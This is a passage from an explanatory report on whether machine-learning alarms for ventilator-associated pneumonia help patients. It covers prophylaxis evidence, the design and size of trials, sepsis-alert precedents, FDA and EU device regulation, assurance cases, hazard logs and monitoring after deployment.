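Treating only flagged patients would avoid 690 courses of amikacin but allow 20 cases that treatment would have prevented. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each course does. The calculation assumes that the drug works equally well at every level of risk, which nobody has tested. The French team could test this without a new trial by running a model on the data recorded before randomisation and comparing the effect of amikacin in high-risk and low-risk patients.

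For comatose patients, a short course of antibiotics soon after intubation has a larger effect. In the largest trial, doctors in nine French ICUs gave patients with brain injury 2 g of ceftriaxone or a placebo within 12 hours of intubation. Early VAP developed in 23 of 162 patients (14%) given ceftriaxone and 51 of 157 (32%) given a placebo. *Early Antibiotic Prophylaxis in Comatose Patients to Prevent Early-Onset Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia* (Antolini, Violini and colleagues, 2026) combined five trials with 735 patients and found a relative risk of 0.46 (0.35 to 0.59), or about one case prevented for every five or six patients treated.

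The pooled trials did not show fewer deaths or fewer late cases, and they provided no data on antibiotic resistance, so Antolini and colleagues do not make a general recommendation. They also describe an observational study in which early antibiotics made no difference, from a unit where only about 8% of similar patients got VAP. Doctors gave the antibiotics for other reasons, so the comparison is weak, but the result fits the idea that prevention achieves little where the risk is already low.

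Selecting patients by coma is a simple prediction rule that a nurse can apply within minutes. A model for this purpose would have to select patients better than that rule, using only data from the first 12 hours. Most of the VAP models in earlier sections need at least a day of records.

The best evidence on survival comes from treating whole units. Klompas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of six trials, run in countries with little antibiotic resistance, that randomised ICUs or periods of time. Antibiotics applied to the mouth and gut, together with a short injected course, reduced hospital deaths by 18%. A later trial that omitted the injections found no benefit in ICUs where resistance was common. A unit that already uses this approach has fewer cases left for a model to help prevent.

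### Earlier samples and earlier treatment

The most natural response to a 24-hour warning is to take a sample for culture before anyone suspects pneumonia, but no trial appears to have tested this. The main difficulty is interpreting the result, because most breathing tubes carry bacteria after a few days and a culture from a patient without symptoms may well be positive. Doctors would then have to decide whether to treat a patient with a high score and a positive culture but no fever and a clear X-ray. Trials of treatment for suspected VAP do not include such patients.

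No one has tested starting antibiotics on a predicted risk alone. The comparison of immediate and culture-initiated treatment discussed earlier included only patients whom doctors already suspected of having pneumonia. An early warning may also speed up treatment less than one would expect. In *Biomarker-guided antibiotic stewardship in suspected ventilator-associated pneumonia (VAPrapid2)*, a trial in 24 UK ICUs, 81% of patients with suspected VAP were already on antibiotics when they entered the trial. For such patients, an alarm might lead doctors to change the drug rather than start one.

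### Harms of acting on a prediction

Because most daily alarms would be false, any harm from responding to them would mainly affect patients who were not going to get VAP. Resistant bacteria that emerge during unnecessary treatment can also spread to other patients. In VAPrapid2, sampling the lung by washing it with fluid caused a small, temporary rise in the need for oxygen, but the trial excluded the patients least likely to tolerate the procedure. An alarm might also make doctors hesitate to remove the breathing tube, which would prolong the exposure that causes VAP.

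Responding to alarms also takes nurses' time. We estimated earlier that a unit with 20 ventilated patients would have three and a half alarms a day. If a nurse needed 20 minutes to respond to each, other patients would lose more than an hour of nursing time a day.

The absence of an alarm can harm patients by reassuring staff. In the Tarragona test set, 2.6% of patients without an alarm had VAP, a low figure mainly because VAP was uncommon in the whole group. Among patients with a fever and a new shadow on the X-ray, perhaps 40% have VAP. If the tool's sensitivity and specificity were the same in these patients, 12% of those without an alarm would have VAP. A doctor who decided not to send a sample from one of them because of a low score would be relying on the 2.6% figure, which describes the whole test set.

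### Why a successful alarm can look wrong

If staff prevent the pneumonia that a model predicted, the record shows a false alarm. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would develop VAP if nobody responded. Another 30 cases occur among the 900 patients it didn't flag.

| Situation | Recorded cases, flagged | Recorded cases, not flagged | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
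| Nobody sees the alarms | 40 | 30 | 40% | 57% |
| Staff respond and halve the risk | 20 | 30 | 20% | 40% |
| Staff respond, and extra cultures add 30 false cases | 50 | 30 | 50% | 63% |

In the middle row, the alarm prevents 20 cases, but its measured accuracy falls. If the hospital then retrained the model on these records, the model would assign such patients a lower risk and stop flagging some of them. Staff would no longer respond to the patients who weren't flagged, and the cases that the alarm had been preventing would return.

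The bottom row shows the opposite error. Clinicians order cultures in response to alarms, some cultures grow harmless bacteria, and a label based on cultures and antibiotics counts those patients as cases. The alarm then seems more accurate than it did when nobody could see it. Both effects can occur together, so accuracy measured after a tool goes live is weak evidence of whether it works. A hospital needs a comparison group in which the model runs but nobody sees the alarms.

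### From a silent trial to a randomised one

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The software scores live patients but clinicians do not see the results | Whether data arrive on time and in the right units; accuracy and false alarms on ordinary days | Whether staff would respond, and whether responding helps |
| Small live evaluation | Staff in one or a few units use the scores | What staff do, how long it takes and what goes wrong | The effect on patients |
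| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or units get the alarms | The effect on patients | Whether other hospitals would see the same effect |

A silent trial can reveal faults that testing on old records can miss. For example, a laboratory result may be filed under the time the blood was drawn, even though it reached the record six hours later. A model tested on old records could then use the result earlier than it would be available at the bedside. Finding such faults takes weeks, but measuring accuracy takes much longer because there are few cases. A unit like Tarragona's has about 15 VAP cases in six months. If the model flagged 12 of them, its sensitivity would be 80%, with a confidence interval of 52% to 96%.

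DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers the small live evaluation. Its checklist includes who used the tool, how it fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice and what errors occurred. For randomised trials, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI the final report. Both date from 2020 and include items on the software version, how the software handles missing or poor-quality data, and what staff are supposed to do with the output. Like TRIPOD+AI, these are guidelines for reporting, so a trial can follow them fully and still be badly designed.

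Randomising individual patients requires fewer patients than randomising whole units, but a nurse who looks after one patient with the alarm and one without may change how they care for both, which makes the groups harder to compare. Researchers therefore often randomise whole units, in a cluster trial. In a stepped-wedge trial, every unit starts without the alarm and switches to it on a randomly chosen date. This suits hospitals that intend to introduce the tool everywhere, but more of the alarm data come from later months, so researchers have to separate the alarm's effect from other changes over time.

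The choice of outcome matters as much, because VAP is a partly subjective diagnosis and staff know whether they have received an alarm. Klompas and colleagues describe how the same problem misled earlier research. Antiseptic mouthwash and probiotics both seemed to reduce VAP, but the effect disappeared when reviewers counted only double-blind trials. A trial of alarms cannot be double-blind, because staff have to respond to them. Outside assessors who do not know about the alarms could judge each case, though any extra cultures taken because of an alarm would still affect the evidence they see. The trial should also measure days on the ventilator and days of antibiotic treatment, which depend less on the diagnosis.

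### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in VAP from 12% to 9%, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level. If they randomise patients individually, the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.0819) / 0.03² ≈ 1,630

or about 3,270 patients altogether. In a cluster trial, patients in the same ICU resemble one another, so each extra patient adds less information. Researchers multiply n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ICU and ρ measures how similar they are. The table assumes 100 patients per ICU.

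| ρ | Design effect | Patients per group | ICUs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,630 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 3,250 | 33 |
| 0.02 | 2.98 | 4,870 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 9,720 | 98 |

A ρ of 0.02 is plausible for VAP. It corresponds to true VAP rates that vary between ICUs with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. The trial would then need 98 ICUs in total. Following 250 patients in each ICU instead of 100 would reduce the number of ICUs only to about 80 and would double the total number of patients.

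Even this may be too optimistic, because a fall from 12% to 9% means preventing a quarter of all cases, and an alarm can help only the patients it flags. If the model flags 70% of future cases in time, staff respond to half of those alarms, and responding prevents 30% of the cases they act on, VAP would fall by 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. That would lower the rate from 12% to 10.7%, and an individually randomised trial would need about 10,000 patients in each group to detect the difference.

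An effect on deaths is even harder to detect, and a VAP trial of realistic size cannot show whether a tool saves lives. By the French estimate of attributable mortality, preventing three cases of VAP per 100 patients would save about one life per 1,000 patients. A trial would need more than three million patients in each group to detect that difference.

### What tests exist

No randomised trial of a VAP prediction tool appears to have been published or registered. *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support* found none among its 39 studies of hospital infections of any kind. The registered VAP projects are at an earlier stage. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *VAP Identification by AI (AI-VAP)* describes a completed observational study of 76 patients in Bellinzona, Switzerland, that aimed to develop algorithms from ventilator data. *Predictive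 analytics in lower respiratory tract infections*, on the same site, plans to use data from 30,000 patients to develop and externally validate models, but not to test what happens when staff act on the predictions.

The Beijing study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a live test. They report that the model flagged 28 of 32 VAP cases a median of 1.5 days early. They also report that appropriate antibiotic use rose from 68.3% to 92.1%, and they call this increase evidence of clinical impact. The paper does not support that claim. Its methods section does not describe this part of the study or identify the 68.3% group, and its ethics statement describes a study of past records with no intervention. If doctors never saw the alerts, the alerts cannot have changed their prescribing.

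The numbers are also inconsistent. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of patients out of 43 or out of the 32 with VAP. The confidence interval around the improvement, 18.5 to 29.1 percentage points, would require about 400 patients or prescriptions in each group, while the reported p-value of 0.016 is consistent with about 30 per group.

### A comparison: alerts for sepsis

Research on alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, provides better evidence on whether alerts can help. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* is the protocol of SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial on 45 hospital wards. Every two months, the software began showing alerts to staff on five more wards. On the wards that had not yet switched, it recorded the same alerts without showing them, which provided a comparison group. The alerts used a simple bedside score,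 not a trained model, and the nurse and doctor had to acknowledge each alert they were shown.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reported that, among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the active alert (relative risk 0.85, confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). Staff also measured lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, more often and ordered more intravenous fluids. The trial began in October 2019, and most wards had not yet switched to the alert when the pandemic arrived. *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that some wards were given over to patients with COVID-19. The analysis adjusted for time, but the effect of such a large disruption is difficult to remove completely.

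*Digital innovation in healthcare*, a non-randomised study, used records of 718,000 patients to examine sepsis screening in English hospital groups. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after screening began, but mortality had already been changing. Once the researchers allowed for earlier trends, the fall was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced a screening tool. A hospital that only compared VAP rates before and after installing a model could similarly credit the model with a change that had begun earlier.

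SCREEN shows that an alert can change outcomes even when the score behind it is crude, as long as staff have a clear and effective response. It is weak evidence for a VAP alarm because patients on ordinary wards get much less attention than ventilated patients, so staff are more likely to learn something new from an alert. Sepsis also causes many more preventable deaths than VAP, and doctors agree more on what to do about it.

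### How clinicians respond to the advice

VAPrapid2 shows how accurate advice about VAP can fail to change treatment, although it did not test a prediction model. Doctors washed fluid from the lungs of patients with suspected VAP, and a laboratory measured two proteins in it that are low when pneumonia is absent. In the intervention group, a low result came with advice to consider stopping antibiotics.

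Of 103 patients in that group, 81 had a usable result and 17 had a low one. Doctors followed the advice for four of these 17 patients and overrode it for 13 (76%, confidence interval about 50% to 93%). The test was wrong in only one of the 17. Patients in both groups spent a median of six of the next seven days on antibiotics. Even if doctors had always followed the advice, it would have applied to only one patient in six.

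These ICUs had agreed in advance, in principle, to accept advice to stop antibiotics. Interviews with staff suggested that habit and fear of missing an infection mattered more than doubts about the test. Results also took more than eight hours on average, and by then most patients were already on treatment. In units that recruited few patients, staff tended to see continuing antibiotics as the safer choice. If that attitude is common, doctors may act on a high VAP score more readily than on a low one, so a tool meant to improve antibiotic prescribing could lead them to prescribe more.

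Clinicians can also trust a model too much. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to judge written cases of acute respiratory failure, including pneumonia. Some saw predictions from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one, with or without an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

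| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard one did good, and the explanations hardly helped clinicians notice its errors. The study used written cases with no real patient at risk, and X-ray images differ from the SHAP charts that accompany many VAP models. Zhang and colleagues write that their SHAP results foster trust, but they did not test this with clinicians and concede that the charts may be hard to interpret. Because greater trust helps only when the model is right, a live evaluation should include cases in which the VAP score is known to be wrong and record how often clinicians overrule it with and without the explanation.

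## Regulation, safety evidence and monitoring after adoption

Before an ICU uses a VAP model on current patients, it has to determine whether the law treats the software as a medical device. This depends on the software's purpose and the data it uses, not on the algorithm, so the same boosted-tree model could be a regulated device in one role and exempt in another.

### When a VAP score is a device in the United States

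US law exempts software that advises clinicians if it meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support, last revised in January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which products the FDA intends to regulate.

| Condition for exemption | FDA's interpretation | A VAP alarm updated every hour |
|---|---|---|
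| The software does not analyse images, test signals or patterns from monitoring equipment | Repeated measurements over time form a pattern | Fails if it uses series of ventilator or monitor readings |
| It works from ordinary medical information | A single test result qualifies, but near-continuous readings do not | Fails for the same inputs |
| It gives a clinician recommendations | A specific diagnosis or instruction is not a recommendation | Probably fails if it tells staff to take a sample |
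| The clinician can review the basis for the advice independently | Clinicians lack the time to do this for urgent decisions | Probably fails |

Software that fails any one of the conditions is a device. FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate from the patient's record and alerts a clinician to deterioration. A real-time VAP model is very similar. Sepsis alarms are also devices. Enforcement also depends on the time horizon. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future heart problems from a few routine facts, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

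The hourly readings would make the software a device even if it met the condition on independent review. It might meet that condition, because VAP is less urgent than a stroke and a doctor deciding whether to take a sample has time to read the chart. A static score from age, diagnosis and reason for intubation, displayed with a list of preventive options, has a better chance of exemption. Its developer would still have to describe the training data and validation in plain language and show which inputs were missing, and a SHAP chart would provide only a small part of this information.

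### What FDA required of sepsis software

Sepsis prediction software is the closest regulatory precedent. In its order on Sepsis ImmunoScore, FDA (2024) put such software in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. The order requires developers to test on representative patients, justify how they decided who had sepsis, and keep the test data separate from the training data. They must report results by site, demographic group and data-acquisition system, and test what happens when inputs are missing. They must also show that clinicians can interpret the output correctly, and they must monitor performance after sale.

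No published VAP model has evidence on all of these points. A model that needs the total length of stay would fail at the outset, because the FDA requires testing under the expected conditions of use, and the total is not known until the stay ends.

The FDA cleared a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health in April 2026 for use in intensive care and ordinary wards (FDA, 2026). The tool uses 115 inputs from the patient's record and updates its prediction within an hour of receiving new data. These inputs include medications and consultation orders, which can reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis, so clearance does not guarantee that a model's predictions are independent of that suspicion. The earlier ImmunoScore was only for patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis and had ordered a blood culture.

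According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the Bayesian tool had a sensitivity of 79.4% and a specificity of 89.5% in 7,732 hospital encounters, but only 11.7% of its flags were correct. This PPV is about the same as that estimated for a daily Tarragona alarm at the Boston VAP rate, so a low PPV does not rule out clearance. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. The comparison was not randomised, so patients whose clinicians responded quickly may have differed from the others.

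No VAP predictor appears to have FDA clearance or to be on the market anywhere. SUPSI's *L'intelligenza artificiale nelle unità di terapia intensiva* describes the Swiss work on ventilator data as a research project. Related products have other uses, such as ClewICU, which warns of unstable circulation up to eight hours ahead, according to Health Exec's *Proactive AI-based ICU patient monitoring cleared for market*. Respiratory Therapy reports that Syncron-E detects attempted breaths that the ventilator misses. CLP Magazine reports that OneBreath, a breath test for pneumonia risk after heart surgery, is still in development.

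### Updating a cleared model

A VAP model may need retraining when patients or record systems change, and a significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application. A predetermined change control plan removes the need for a new application when the developer has described the change in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on such plans. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* states that a plan should cover the intended modifications, the methods for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact.

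For a VAP model, a plan might allow the developer to refit the trees once a year on the same inputs. It could require the new version to match the old one's sensitivity on a fixed test set, produce no more false alarms and have a calibration slope between 0.8 and 1.2. If the new version failed, the old one would stay in use. The plan would not cover adding CT scans as an input or extending the tool to children.

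A small unit sees too few cases of ventilator-associated pneumonia to show that a new version of a model is as good as the old one, so developers would have to pool data from several hospitals. According to the FDA (2026) database, the Bayesian sepsis tool has no authorised change plan.

FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

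### The European Union

EU law has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its manufacturer intends to predict or diagnose disease in individual patients, such as a VAP model. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

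A VAP alarm would most likely be in class IIb, because a delayed diagnosis can seriously harm a ventilated patient. A manufacturer might argue for IIa because staff still examine the patient, while a strict assessor might argue for III. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the product before sale.

That outside assessment also makes the software "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The developer will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and demonstrate accuracy and robustness. The hospital will have to follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the tool and monitor how it works.

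These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for "stand-alone" high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety laws. The later date applies to a VAP model because it is a medical device, even though it is stand-alone software in the everyday sense. The delay does not affect the MDR's requirements, which already apply.

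Some of the AI Act's duties may never apply in full, because the Commission can limit them where product law already contains similar requirements for AI (CADE Project, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*). However, medical devices did not get the full exemption that machinery received. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, written before the final text appeared, medical devices were expected to remain under both the AI Act and product law.

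### Tools that hospitals build for themselves

Most VAP models come from hospitals and universities, not companies. The MDR lets a hospital make and use its own device without a notified body if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital must still meet the general safety requirements, run a quality system, publish a declaration and review its experience with the device, and it may not transfer the device to another legal entity. It is less clear whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, because they depend on an outside assessment that in-house devices do not need.

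The dashboard that Berrueta and colleagues built in Tarragona could fit this exemption while it stays in its own hospital. The exemption would no longer cover it if another hospital used it on patients. The team could still test the model on another hospital's old records before deciding whether to seek approval.

The US position is less settled. FDA's four conditions apply to what software does, regardless of who wrote it, but the agency has mostly dealt with companies that sell products. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic hospitals build and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* instead recommends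 one approach for every tool, whoever develops it. A wrong score poses the same risk to a patient whether a hospital or a company built the model, but a tool used in one unit can harm far fewer people than one sold to hundreds of hospitals.

### An assurance case for a sampling alert

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a tool is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Consider a tool that flags ventilated adults for airway sampling within 24 hours. Its top claim might read:

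*In this unit, version 1.0 at its fixed threshold is acceptably safe for prompting staff to consider an airway sample within 24 hours, in adults ventilated for more than 48 hours whom nobody is already investigating or treating for pneumonia.*

Without the last restriction, the tool could look accurate by flagging patients whose doctors had already ordered a culture. "Acceptably safe" needs a definition, such as no more than nine unnecessary samples for each useful one and no added delay in diagnosing the patients the tool misses.

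In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building such arguments. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the team writes down a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them. The table groups the claims for the sampling alert under four headings.

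| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the records represent this unit's patients, and the labels are accurate enough | Clinicians' review of a random sample of labels; a comparison of every input with the training data | Unchecked billing codes; patients without VAP assessed only on their last ventilator day |
| Model: it finds enough cases early, with a tolerable number of false alarms | Results for every ventilated day before the first culture order, with calibration and subgroups | An AUROC from one selected hour per patient |
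| Integration: live inputs match the training inputs and arrive in time | A silent trial and deliberate fault tests | Laboratory results filed under the time of the blood draw |
| Use: staff respond sensibly and do not treat silence as an all-clear | A small live evaluation that includes wrong scores | Staff ignoring flags, or starting antibiotics because of a flag alone |

The Tarragona team could make a fairly good start on integration because its models already run on the information system that supplied the training data. Its evidence for the model claim is weak until the team uses the models to score ordinary ventilator days, and it has published nothing on how staff use the dashboard. Strong evidence in one row cannot make up for a gap in another, because a well-calibrated model is still dangerous if it receives the wrong patient's results.

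In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this kind of work for an ICU model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis. They defined four hazardous situations and checked the model's recommendations in MIMIC-III. The model made fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors in three of the situations, with no significant difference in the fourth. The team then retrained it with the hazards built into its objective. For VAP, a similar check could count how often a model fails to flag patients with a rising fever and increasing oxygen needs.

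An assurance case can also become paperwork written to defend a decision already made. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft found that the people who prepared its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe. Someone outside the project should try to refute each claim in the case before clinicians start using the tool.

### Hazards and how to test for them

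England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it. A hospital that builds its own tool has to meet both. Each standard requires a hazard log, a safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician with training in risk management. The team rates every hazard by severity and likelihood, records the controls and then rates the remaining risk. A log for the sampling alert might include the following entries.

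| Hazard | Effect | Control | Test before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late laboratory data | The model uses yesterday's results and misses a worsening infection | Show the age of each result; withhold the score if a key result is too old | Delay results by 12 hours in a copy of the system and count the lost flags |
| Wrong units | C-reactive protein of 30 mg/L enters as 30 mg/dL and raises the risk falsely | Read the unit with every value; reject values without one | Send the same test patient in both units |
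| Sensor failure | A detached probe records 33 °C and hides a fever | Check for implausible or frozen readings and treat them as missing | Insert faulty readings into old records |
| Unnoticed outage | No flags appear, and staff take this to mean low risk | Display the time of the last score; alert technical staff automatically | Cut the data feed and time how long detection takes |
| False reassurance | A doctor cancels a sample because there is no flag | Never display "low risk"; teach staff how many cases the tool misses | Present written cases with missed pneumonia |

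Staff cannot tell from a lack of alarms that the software has stopped working. In a unit like Tarragona's, with five or six eligible patients on ventilators at a time, a daily alarm would sound about 0.9 times a day. If alarms occurred independently, 41% of days (e^−0.9) and about 7% of three-day periods would have no alarms even when the software was working. Alarms tend to recur in the same patients, which makes periods without alarms even more common. An automatic check that the software has produced a score for every ventilated patient can detect an outage within an hour.

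### A sepsis alert that failed in use

Without local checks, a hospital can adopt a model that performs much worse than its developer reported. Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, supplied the Epic Sepsis Model to hundreds of US hospitals and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

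In its response to the White House, UC San Diego blames the poor performance of a widely deployed sepsis model, apparently the same one, on its use of antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor. Giang's VAP model has the same weakness.

The sepsis alert failed to transfer to Michigan, and how often it fired also changed over time. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that daily alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the additional alerts were probably correct, because the remaining patients were sicker. Michigan nevertheless turned the alerts off in April 2020 because so many were spurious, as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Clinician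 and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

### What to monitor, and how soon it shows

Changes in the inputs are visible first, because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. One common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of values in range i in the training data and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose 40% of C-reactive protein values were low, 35% medium and 25% high in training, and the shares are now 20%, 30% and 50%. The index is 0.14 + 0.01 + 0.17, or 0.32. A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The cause could be a change of units, a new laboratory machine or sicker patients. The index can't distinguish between these, so staff need to investigate. The hospital should also track the share of missing values, since boosted trees use whether a value is missing to make predictions.

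Alarm counts are available just as quickly but vary a lot by chance. The Tarragona-sized unit would have about six alarms a week, and anything from two to 11 would be normal. A single week with 12 alarms is a reason to check the inputs, and several such weeks in a row point to a real change.

Accuracy takes much longer to assess. Cultures take days, and reviewers must then decide whether the patient had VAP, so the figures are at least a week or two old. In a unit that expects 29 cases a year, chance alone could produce anywhere from 19 to 40. The true risk could therefore rise or fall by a quarter without the unit detecting it, even after a year of calibration data. Hospitals that use the same tool would detect drift sooner by pooling results, as long as they also look at each site separately.

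Testing subgroups separately leaves even fewer VAP cases for each estimate. If the tool flags eight of ten trauma patients with VAP, its sensitivity is 80%, but the confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. Trauma patients should still be checked separately, because the models trained on nurses' charts in Boston had no trauma cases in their training data. Performance should also be checked by skin colour, because pulse oximeters tend to overestimate oxygen saturation in patients with darker skin, and a model that uses saturation may therefore flag them too late.

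Alarms can prompt extra cultures, which can add false cases to the labels. Reviewers should therefore judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients without knowing which were flagged. Reviewing only flagged patients would leave out cases the model missed.

### Limits for pausing or withdrawing the tool

A hospital should set its limits before the tool goes live, because people who have invested in it will find reasons to delay acting on them. The figures below are illustrative.

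| Signal | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No new score for a ventilated patient | 2 hours | Show "not running" and return to usual practice |
| Wrong units or wrong patient | One confirmed case | Pause at once |
| Missing values for a main input | Twice the rate in the silent trial for two days | Investigate; pause if the cause is unknown |
| Alarm count | Above the expected range for two weeks in a row | Investigate; pause if the inputs have shifted |
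| Serious harm linked to a flag or a missed case | One case | Pause until the safety officer has reviewed it |
| PPV over 12 months | Below 10% | Raise the threshold and retest, or withdraw |

The 10% limit follows from the judgement that it is acceptable to take nine unnecessary samples to get one useful one. A daily alarm from the 24-hour Tarragona model would probably fail this test in its first year, because the earlier estimate of its PPV in its own unit was about 8%. The hospital must also decide in advance how early an alarm can come and still count as correct.

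### Who answers for what

The developer is responsible for the design, the original evidence, clear instructions and safe updates. Only the developer can tell hospitals about a fault that another site has found. The hospital is responsible for choosing the tool, connecting it to the right data, testing it on its own patients, training staff and turning it off. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* advises hospitals to treat local validation as "nonnegotiable", citing the Epic model as the reason. A hospital that builds its own tool has both sets of duties.

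Clinicians remain responsible for examining the patient and deciding whether to sample or treat. FDA requires sepsis software to state that its output should not be the sole basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis. But this warning is a weak safeguard. A nurse at the bedside cannot tell that a laboratory feed is six hours late, and FDA itself points out that people rely too much on automated advice, especially under time pressure. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians became much less accurate when the model was biased.

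*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that US provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their products. Their argument concerns generative AI but also applies to boosted trees. It is convincing for design faults but much less so for local ones, since a developer cannot see that one hospital has changed its laboratory units. Guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI calls for local validation and continuous monitoring, but legal scholars think many smaller hospitals would be unable to do this (OR Manager, 2025).

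### Strict approval or faster local use?

Supporters of strict approval can point to the Epic model, which spread to hundreds of hospitals before an independent team published the model's poor results. They can also cite VAP models that use the total length of stay, and test sets made up of patients' last days on the ventilator. The teams that made these choices did not see them as errors, and a hospital that reviews its own tool may overlook them too. An outside assessor who asks for results under real conditions of use would probably find such errors.

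Critics reply that the rules delay useful tools. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* argues that hospitals hold back from using decision support software when they cannot predict whether an ordinary feature will make it a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes similar complaints that FDA's 2022 guidance went beyond the law. FDA took almost 14 months to clear the Bayesian sepsis tool. A single ICU with 29 VAP cases a year could hardly justify such a process for its own model, even if it suited the ICU's patients better than a commercial one. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* adds that continuing regulatory duties favour large vendors.

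Regulators also cannot detect later problems when they approve a device for sale. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* therefore proposes regular retesting and closer surveillance of the AI devices most likely to harm patients. Such checks would have helped with the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020, which no test on earlier patients could have predicted.

It is hard to show that strict rules harm patients by delaying VAP tools, because no such tool has yet been shown to help them. A reasonable compromise would let a hospital run its own model without full commercial approval if it publishes the assurance case, has outsiders review it and commits to limits beyond which it will withdraw the model. The tool would need full approval once it moved to other hospitals, where its developers can no longer watch it directly. The case for a faster regulatory route would be much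 stronger if a trial showed that a VAP alert shortened ventilation or reduced antibiotic use.
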